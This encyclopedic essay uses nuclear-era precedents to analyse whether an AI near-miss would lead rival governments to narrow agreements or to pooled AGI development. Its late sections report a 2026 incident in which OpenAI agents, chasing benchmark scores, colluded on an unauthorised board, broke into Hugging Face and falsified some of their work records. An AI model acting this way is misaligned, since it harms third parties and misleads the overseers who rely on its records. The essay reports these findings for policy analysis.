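# Narrow international agreements after an AI near-miss

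## The agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis

Narrow international agreements after an AI near-miss are limited deals that rival governments might make once an advanced AI system had come close to causing a catastrophe. A near-miss is an event that did not lead to catastrophe but that people recognised could have. The recognition matters because a danger nobody notices doesn't change policy. A narrow agreement restricts or regulates one activity and leaves each state's own AI programme in place. The alternative is pooled development, in which states replace rival national programmes with one jointly governed project to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Plausible narrow agreements include pledges that humans will control the launch of nuclear weapons, prompt warning of AI incidents, limits on particular kinds of training or deployment, and shared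 testing of advanced models.

The closest precedent comes from nuclear weapons. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had agreed to set up a direct communications line between their capitals and had signed, with Britain, a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, though neither agreement required them to give up any warheads.

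By then, an offer to pool atomic development had already failed. In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. The Baruch Plan failed because the two sides disagreed about the order of disarmament and controls, and about the veto. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs until the controls were working. A few days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and settling the controls afterwards. Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto the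 punishment of a violator, and the Soviet government would not give up its veto in a United Nations where the Western powers could usually muster the votes. At the end of December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### October 1962

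In the summer of 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly agreed with Fidel Castro to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American aircraft photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and on 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of the island. By 26 October American forces were at DEFCON 2, which meant that war involving the bomber and missile forces was imminent, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a summary by the State Department's Office of the Historian. That day Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, offering to stop shipping arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade.

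Khrushchev's letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from Moscow to the White House. The American embassy's covering note, in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), gives the time of its delivery by messenger as 4:43 p.m. in Moscow, or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. Staff then had to translate it, transmit it to the State Department and get it to the White House. A copy of the same telegram, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), bears a note that the White House received it at 9:15 that evening.

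Improvised channels of communication misled people. On the day of Khrushchev's letter, a Soviet intelligence officer, Alexander Fomin, took the ABC News reporter John Scali to lunch and suggested much the same terms. Kennedy's advisers took the lunch and the letter for a single coordinated offer, but Fomin was acting on his own initiative, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, a day-by-day history of the crisis.

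On 27 October a second letter arrived with a harder condition, that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess which letter reflected Khrushchev's real position, and Kennedy chose to answer the first and ignore the second. Meanwhile a missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Kennedy (1962) explained the next day, in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the stray plane was unarmed and sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests, and that its pilot had made a navigational error. Soviet commanders had no quick way to learn this while the plane was overhead.

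By then both leaders had stopped relying on diplomatic cables. Khrushchev broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy replied to it "even though the official text has not yet reached me". In the same message he wrote that developments had been approaching "a point where events could have become unmanageable".

In *Nuclear Hotlines*, the security scholar Steven Miller (2020) calls the crisis a near-miss and credits the escape to "some combination of deft handling and dumb luck". He explains that both governments saw the need for better communication because a nuclear war would be so destructive that neither was likely to start one on purpose. If war came, it would probably come through an accident or a misreading, and a leader who could explain himself quickly would have some chance of correcting a misreading.

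### The hotline

The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban Missile Crisis. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, proposed a direct link between the superpowers in 1958, according to Electrospaces' *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a blog history of the system. In 1960 the editor of *Parade* magazine published an open letter urging both leaders to set one up. Military officers and State Department diplomats reportedly objected because they didn't want a president talking to Moscow without their knowledge.

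Both governments had already proposed better communications as part of plans for worldwide disarmament. In September 1961 Kennedy presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations that included a study of war through "failure of communication", and an American draft treaty of April 1962 called for "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government. The Soviet Union added a similar provision to its own draft that July, three months before the crisis. According to the State Department narrative in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet measures "were not separable from the rest of the Soviet program", which was a plan for general and complete disarmament.

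The Cuban Missile Crisis made the United States and the Soviet Union willing to agree on a direct communications link by itself. On 12 December 1962, American diplomats gave the disarmament committee in Geneva a working paper on reducing the risk of war by accident, and argued that governments could adopt its measures together or separately. The Soviet Union accepted the direct link on 5 April 1963, and the two delegations signed the agreement on 20 June. No new technology had appeared since the previous summer, and telegraph cables already ran between the capitals.

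The two governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is three short paragraphs long, followed by a technical annex. A wire circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried service messages and served as a backup. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet, with a year's spare parts, so that Moscow could write in Russian, Washington could write in English, and the receiving side would translate. Under the annex, Moscow paid the cable rental as far as Helsinki, Washington paid as far as London, and they split the cost of the stretch in between.

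The hotline's encryption shows how two hostile governments could share a system without revealing their secrets. Each side prepared the coding tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. A Norwegian manufacturer sold the encryption machines commercially for about a thousand dollars, so neither government had to reveal its own methods, according to Electrospaces.

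The annex provides only for teleprinters, so the hotline was never a red telephone, though the belief is so common that even the Office of the Historian describes it as a telephone link. Electrospaces gives two reasons for using text. A written message gives the recipient time to think and consult before replying, while a phone call requires an immediate answer, which may be a bad one if the leader is under pressure. Also, engineers in the 1960s could hardly make voice encryption strong enough for heads of government. Kennedy seems to have worried mostly about temper. When the Soviet Union accepted the proposal, the American news magazine Time reported that he thought a few heated words on the phone might lead to war.

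Text was still much faster than the embassies had been. The original teletype ran at 66 words a minute, so it would have carried Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which was about 3,000 words long, in roughly 45 minutes. Even with translation, the delay would have fallen from most of a day to perhaps a few hours.

The memorandum requires only that each government keep its end of the line working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. Neither government has a duty to send a message, to reply to one, to tell the truth in one, or to warn the other side of an accident. The American working paper had argued that the line should be reserved for emergencies in general, and that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance the situations that would call for it. Miller concludes that leaders can use the hotline for whatever they like, including threats, and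 can also ignore it, as they sometimes have. A duty to warn of certain nuclear accidents came only with a separate agreement in 1971.

Diplomats now call such an arrangement a confidence-building measure, meaning an exchange of information or a rule of conduct that aims to prevent misunderstanding and does not limit capability. Kennedy (1963), announcing the signature, called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that wider measures would follow. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, warned that weapons control systems were becoming "more and more independent of the people who create them" (quoted in Marsden, *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*), a problem that a teleprinter could do little about.

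### The test ban

The campaign to stop nuclear testing was older than the campaign for a hotline, and it had public support. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with a yield of about 15 megatons, nearly twice what its designers expected. Fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the inhabitants of a nearby atoll. In May 1955 the Soviet Union included an end to testing in a general disarmament proposal, and negotiations continued on and off for eight years.

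Most of the trouble was over verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* quotes the two opening positions in the talks, from 1956. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to President Eisenhower that no country could set off a nuclear explosion without others recording it, so fear of exposure would be a sufficient guarantee. Eisenhower replied that only the largest explosions were certain to be detected. Western governments also feared that unchecked pledges would comfort the public "with illusions of secure progress toward disarmament". Their argument applies to narrow agreements in general, because a weak one might do harm by persuading people that somebody had dealt with the danger.

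In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a monitoring system to detect nuclear tests. It would have needed 170 to 180 control posts on land, ten more on ships, and regular aircraft flights. Even then, they agreed, some underground tremors could not be identified from a distance as earthquakes or explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. American underground tests soon showed that the experts' methods for telling a bomb from an earthquake worked less well than they had thought, and that tremors below 4.75 on the Richter scale needed further research.

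The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, relying on public statements that each power had qualified differently. The pause lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. The United States followed two weeks later.

The test ban talks stalled over inspections. The Soviet government would accept no more than three a year on its territory, while American negotiators had first asked for between twelve and twenty and then for between eight and ten. After the missile crisis, the gap briefly looked bridgeable. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 that with Cuba settled they could now solve "a far simpler question", the ending of nuclear tests, and he accepted inspections in principle. But within weeks of a crisis full of crossed messages, the two governments had misunderstood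 each other about the key number in the talks. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four inspections a year would be enough. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, written on 28 December and released the next month, Kennedy (1963) replied that Dean had mentioned no number except eight to ten.

Khrushchev replied on 7 January that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had accepted two or three visits a year only for the sake of an agreement. The Americans eventually lowered their demand to seven a year, but the Soviet Union refused that too.

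The two sides disagreed about more than whether to allow seven inspections a year or three, so a compromise at five would not have settled the dispute. Khrushchev suspected that inspectors would spy on the way to the site, and Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against it. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspections to regions where earthquakes are common, but Kennedy replied that tremors elsewhere would be the most suspicious. They also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would sit on the teams, and what sort of tremor would justify a visit.

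The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, which would have required inspectors. This idea, too, came from before the crisis. The Office of the Historian's *List of Documents* includes a July 1961 telegram from the Moscow embassy on negotiations for a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests. In 1962 the Soviet Union rejected an Anglo-American proposal that left underground tests alone, but on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev called for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Both sides agreed that their existing detection systems could detect tests in those three environments. An explosion in the open air throws radioactive debris into winds that cross borders, so American aircraft could collect it without entering Soviet territory. The American plane that lost its way during the crisis had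 been sent to collect such debris.

Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days. American, Soviet and British ministers signed on 5 August.

It is hard to say how much of this the crisis caused. Khrushchev drew the connection in his December letter, and Kennedy had named a test ban as a priority in his message of 28 October. But the crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections, which continued for another eight months. The crisis seems to have made both leaders want an agreement badly enough to accept the one that was available.

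Article I forbids each party to test a nuclear weapon, or to set off "any other nuclear explosion", in the three environments. The quoted phrase covers peaceful explosions, because nobody could reliably tell them from weapon tests without extra controls. Underground explosions remain lawful unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that sets them off. The parties also promise not to help or encourage anyone else to test in the prohibited environments. The treaty provides for no inspectors, creates no organisation and does not limit how many weapons a state may build. Both superpowers went on testing underground.

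The preamble is much more ambitious than the articles. In it, the three governments name general and complete disarmament as their principal aim and say they seek to end all nuclear tests "for all time". The American Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October 1963. France and China did not sign. France had said it would keep testing until the other powers agreed to nuclear disarmament.

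The exemption for underground tests has lasted longer than the argument that produced it. Any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed extending the ban to every environment, and enough states supported them to force a conference, which met in January 1991. At the conference, the United States said it would block the change.

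## Why a near-miss favours narrow agreements over pooled development

Kennedy and Khrushchev both came out of the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened, but the agreements they signed over the next ten months did not require either country to scrap any weapons. This makes sense if governments weigh the danger a safety measure removes against what they must give up for it. A near-miss makes the danger look larger but has much less effect on what they must give up.

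Let p be the chance of disaster as a government perceives it, L the loss if the disaster happens, and e the share of the danger that a measure would remove. The measure is then worth p × e × L to that government. Let c be the cost of the measure, on the same scale as L. Most of c is relative power, including the damage a state would suffer if its rival cheated while it complied. The government accepts the measure when p × e × L is greater than c, which rearranges to:

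p > c / (e × L)

Each measure therefore has its own threshold, and when a near-miss raises p, a government passes the low thresholds first. The numbers below are illustrative, with L set at 100.

| Measure | e | c | Threshold for p | Net gain at p = 1% | Net gain at p = 5% | Net gain at p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Pooled development | 0.6 | 10 | about 17% | −9.4 | −7.0 | +2.0 |

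Suppose a scare raises p from 1% to 5%. The government now thinks disaster is five times as likely, but it agrees only to the hotline. Pooled development would remove six times as much danger as the hotline but cost fifty times as much. Even a joint project that removed all of the danger would be justified only if p were above 10%. The hotline also makes pooling slightly harder to justify afterwards. If the joint project would cover everything the hotline does, pooling now removes only a further half of the original danger, and its threshold rises to about 20%.

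The result depends heavily on L. If L is 1,000, the thresholds fall to 0.2% and 1.7%, and the same scare is enough to justify both measures. Much of the disagreement between advocates of pooled development and the officials who pass over it may be about the value of L. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will set L far above any loss of national power, while a government that expects a bad but recoverable disaster will set it lower.

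Both governments also have to accept an agreement, and the one that is ahead usually has more to lose. President Trump's remarks in July 2026 suggest how high his government sets c. "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," he told reporters, as quoted in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). On 8 September his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a syndicated column in Jewish World Review called the episode the latest warning shot. The attack may have raised the administration's p, but not enough to justify a pause.

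Proposing an ambitious measure also gives a rival leverage. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that a government that looks too eager for arms control invites its rival to demand concessions elsewhere, and uses the war in Ukraine as its example. A hotline is too small a measure to give a rival much leverage.

### What inspectors give away

Fear of cheating seems enough to explain why states turn down costly agreements. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it isn't, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side look. They model one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal without inspectors can hold if

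δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. δ, slightly below 1, discounts the payoff because it comes a period later. The left-hand side is the expected punishment. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race, so it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. A cheater loses that reward if the secret effort succeeds, since everyone then learns of the new weapon, or if it fails and the watching state notices, which happens with probability τ.

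If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the two states need no inspectors. Otherwise the state that might arm has to open its territory to raise τ, and inspectors will learn more than whether it is complying. They may learn how to attack a base, or how weak its defences are. No deal is possible when the watching state needs more openness than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. They prove that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

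The two naval treaties signed in Washington and London between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build in open yards where spies and reporters could watch. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to military use, and only intrusive inspection would have shown the difference. Britain refused such inspection partly because it would have revealed how low its stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about showing the "bareness of the cupboard".

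In a later case, states did reach an agreement. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that they could not let Soviet inspectors do the same in the United States. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 settled for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman studied only a few cases, which they chose themselves, but the arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The 1963 test ban, which covered only explosions that the parties could detect from outside, also fits this pattern.

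AI is a hard case by the same criteria. Inspections must be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce or close to a civilian product. Coe and Vaynman note that this makes warships easier to limit than cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states don't want to limit technology with valuable civilian uses. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy, and the data centre that produced it may also hold a company's trade secrets and its customers' data.

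A hotline avoids the trade-off between verification and secrecy because neither side has anything to inspect. Under pooled development, the trade-off is severe. Each government would share its researchers and methods with its rival every day, and would still need to know that the rival wasn't hiding a better project elsewhere.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors, more open societies, or a neutral monitor that reports only on compliance could ease the trade-off. Neutral monitors have a poor record, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s. Openness would help the United States and China less than it would help two democracies.

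### Proposals ready before the crisis

A scare probably fades, and p falls with it, so a measure has to be ready while people are still afraid, as proposals for the hotline and the partial test ban were in 1962. If nobody has drafted the measure, officials must first settle who pays, who votes and who inspects.

When Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was asked why pooled development had so little support, he first answered that it went against some parties' interests. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says he now thinks that answer was wrong, and that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states. On this view, c is partly uncertainty, and careful drafting would lower it.

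Detailed plans have since appeared. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, includes a treaty in plain English. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought drafted the plan in case some event suddenly changes political opinion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a deal to halt the race to build such AI rather than build it jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and tracks AI chips, because the parties would not trust each other. No government has adopted either draft as policy, which is some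 evidence that Brundage's first answer was at least half right.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported both pooled development and a narrower measure. In January 2026, in remarks quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), he described his old dream of an international laboratory where the world's best minds would take the final steps to AGI together. In July he proposed an American-led standards body, which he hoped to have running within months. AI companies would at first show it new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The administration had preferred to leave AI alone until the alarm over the hacking ability of an Anthropic model, which Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) calls "the Mythos scare". Hassabis said that his talks with the administration were going well. The scare had made the American government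 receptive to a testing body, but the international laboratory was still only an aspiration.

### Proposals for pooled development

Advocates often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two reasons for such a project. Large projects have fixed costs beyond the budgets of universities and even of some countries, and a project with members from every region would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy than a company or a single state.

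The label "CERN for AI" also covers plans that would not build frontier models. Some would rent out computing power or study AI safety, and Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, uses the label for a response by scientists to AI's effect on research. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, which counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under the name, with several incompatible purposes. Pooled development therefore has less support than the popularity of the phrase suggests.

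The most demanding version of pooled development is MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, introduced in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). *Taking control* (2023) describes it as the world's only AGI project, with closed facilities, an isolated network and security clearances for staff. A worldwide cap on training computation would stop anyone else from competing. If it worked, MAGIC would remove more of the danger than any other version, but it would require every government to give up its own programme. Andrea Miotti, who helped write the proposal, now calls for something simpler to state. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues for a ban now, "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

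Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, make the best argument for pooling between rivals. They note that nuclear disarmament can pay because money not spent on missiles can go to schools. AI doesn't offer that saving, because the same model that helps an army also speeds up science and makes a country rich, so neither power will give it up. But one country can copy a model to another at no cost, and a country that has the leader's model is no longer behind. A promise to share models would fail, since either side could secretly build a better one and share only the worse one. They therefore want a joint laboratory that is the best in the world, with both countries' top researchers and most of their governments' AI money. It would make one base model and adapt it separately for each country.

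The argument doesn't fully account for cheating. The joint laboratory removes the incentive for a secret project only while it stays ahead, and its model would give each government an excellent starting point for one. Keeping the laboratory ahead would require each side to check the other's spending and chips, which brings back the transparency–security trade-off. Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, so the country with more chips would give up its advantage. Even people who favour cooperation don't ask for that now. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise keeping export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks.

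Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tries to reduce what the United States would give up by pooling development. It bases its proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications system, rather than on CERN, because it argues that AGI will mostly have commercial uses. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and all members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for the data centres.

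Forethought doesn't propose China as a founder because it presumes Washington would refuse, though it would encourage China to join later. In the terms of the rule, leaving China out at first lowers c for the United States but also lowers e, because the race that worries most people would continue if China stayed out. Forethought also admits that more participants could make secrets harder to keep, that bureaucracy could slow the project or make it incompetent, and that a monopoly on AGI could concentrate power dangerously. The project would also bring AGI sooner by funding much larger training runs than companies would otherwise attempt, which Forethought accepts in return for control over when to stop.

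Other plans leave out both leading powers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", and Taipei Times (2025) carried a proposal for an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments built to compete with Boeing. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes starting with European states and a few partners such as Britain and Canada. These countries have less to give up, since none of them leads the field. But a successful project would add a competitor to the race, and Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, thinks success is unlikely because middle powers have tried for years without getting near the frontier. Pooling among these countries is the kind a scare could most easily produce, but it would do the least about the dangers in American or Chinese laboratories.

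### Lessons from the Baruch Plan

The history of the atomic bomb gives advocates of pooling some encouragement, because the Baruch Plan was official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that ideas that would normally sound naive can become official policy when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that international politics has ruptured. An AI near-miss could create both conditions.

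Zaidi and Dafoe also found that support for the plan was thin. Baruch and his advisers wanted a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromise, and they dropped the idea once the Soviet Union refused their proposal. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so an arms race didn't frighten them much. The plan called for a survey of Soviet uranium before the Americans gave up anything. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have rescued the plan, and that it might have succeeded only if history had been very different,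 for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally powerful. They note that this is a single case.

AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways that make pooling harder. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most AI, so a government would have to buy out, merge or command the companies before it had anything to pool. Additional nuclear weapons are also worth little once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so a government that gives up a lead can't tell how much it is giving up.

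A joint project may also take too long to set up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes institutions modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and the non-proliferation treaty, acknowledges that building them may take years or decades. Companies release new models every few months, so a joint project could start work long after the models that caused the scare were retired. A hotline or a duty to notify doesn't depend on which models exist.

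The difference that most favours pooling is that AI can endanger the people who build it. An atomic bomb in an American bunker threatened Moscow much more than Washington, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm its own country first. Goldstein and Salib compare this to 1985, when President Reagan asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether their countries would join forces against invading aliens, and Gorbachev agreed that they would. If the most advanced model is a danger to its owner, a lead in AI is worth less and c falls. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the accident risks of AI are subtle and can sound fantastic, whereas anyone could see what a bomb did to a city. Until something goes visibly wrong, a government has little reason to take the danger to itself into account.

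### Shocks that could lead to pooling

A near-miss could therefore lead to more than a hotline if it reduced what governments would lose by pooling development, as well as making them more afraid. In the illustrative numbers, a scare that raises p to 5% is enough for pooled development if it also cuts c from 10 to below 3. The event most likely to do that is a loss of control inside a leading laboratory, where the developers fail to stop their own model and the danger falls on their own country. A similar failure in the other country soon afterwards would have a greater effect, because neither government could then blame the other's carelessness. Each government would also need evidence that its own experts could examine, or it might suspect its rival of staging a scare to slow it down.

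An AI-assisted attack by one state on another would raise p just as much but push states away from pooling. The victim would see a rival's capability, want one of its own, and trust the rival less. The same is true of many accidents in which one country's system harms another's. In those cases c rises along with p, which makes a hotline more attractive and pooling less likely.

Forethought describes a different kind of shock, one that convinces American leaders that AI is about to start improving itself very quickly. It thinks this would make an international project more likely, because the United States would offer more for help and its allies would fear losing all control over their future. The allies could threaten to withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips. Forethought considers it more likely that leaders will go on treating AI as something like electricity or the internet.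 Even leaders who changed their minds might decide that AI was now too valuable to share, in which case c would rise too. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals.

A disaster with many victims would raise p more than any near-miss could, and might also show that the existing narrow agreements had failed. Yet the destruction of two cities in August 1945 was not enough to put the atomic bomb under international control.

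## What the United States and China agreed after the AI incidents of 2026

The events of 2026 partly test this argument. The scare over Anthropic's Mythos model came in April, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In September the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and in November their leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither government agreed to slow its AI development, let alone pool it with the other's. This is roughly what we would expect from a comparison with 1962. But the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI in May, two months before the break-in, so the incidents may have influenced the agreements less than the order of events suggests.

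### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack grew out of a test that OpenAI began on 8 July, when it set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But it had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, and those agents found one another while looking for ways to cheat. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

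These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read over a thousand unedited records of the agents' work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text, but the investigators report that they disclosed any important removals. Until they published on 26 August, the public had thought that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

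The agents seem to have wanted a better test score. They believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating, and they hoped that data held at Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think learning this mattered more to the agents than stealing the answers, since many were already sure that their tasks had no answer. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the other agents, and once the attack was under way, more than 90% of those active on the message board took part.

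The agents became able to run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and then got into its internal systems. Activity fell sharply on 12 July. By then, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the agents had found little that helped with the scorer. The attack might well have lasted longer if they had found more that helped. OpenAI agents later got into OpenAI's own infrastructure too, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that intrusion.

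Investigators may struggle to establish what happened in the next such case because agents may falsify the records of their actions. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. The agents meant to fool the scorer, not people, but a government trying to explain an incident to a rival would have to rely on the same sort of record.

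OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. However, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed everything by the day the two reports came out.

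The attack was a weak near-miss at best. Cotra, quoted in Defense One (2026), called it "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents doing what their programmers had not intended. Experts told the same outlet that later AI hacks could make the July ones look quaint. They seem to have feared the next attack more than this one, whereas in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the danger lay in the crisis itself. Agents pursuing a test score can do a lot of damage to a company, but a catastrophe would take several further steps. The governments' response is therefore evidence only of how they act after a mild scare.

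### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Bessent became the main American voice in the AI talks. His concern went back to April, when he met Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, and the chief executives of the biggest banks to discuss the risks of Mythos, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. Payment rails are the networks that move money between banks, so an AI that could break into them was a matter for the Treasury. Bessent then moved the administration away from its hands-off approach and helped shape an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models.

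Mythos also worried Beijing, although it took longer. Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying China the model. In the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains that this suspicion gave way to a more practical fear that American companies might build powerful hacking tools and keep them from Chinese users, while China's telecoms and infrastructure remained exposed to them. This gave China its own reason to support a protocol on "best practices", which could cover misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and crisis communication.

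Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May. On 15 May MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to set up shared guardrails for the most powerful models. That probably overstated the agreement. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they used similar words with different meanings, which she calls a "mutually useful ambiguity". The governments did agree to begin talks on AI. By 21 July officials were planning to hold them before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first such talks under the Trump administration.

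Each side attributed the talks to the other's weakness, and neither explanation involved an accident. Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were ahead, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese state media and commentators said in July that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times.

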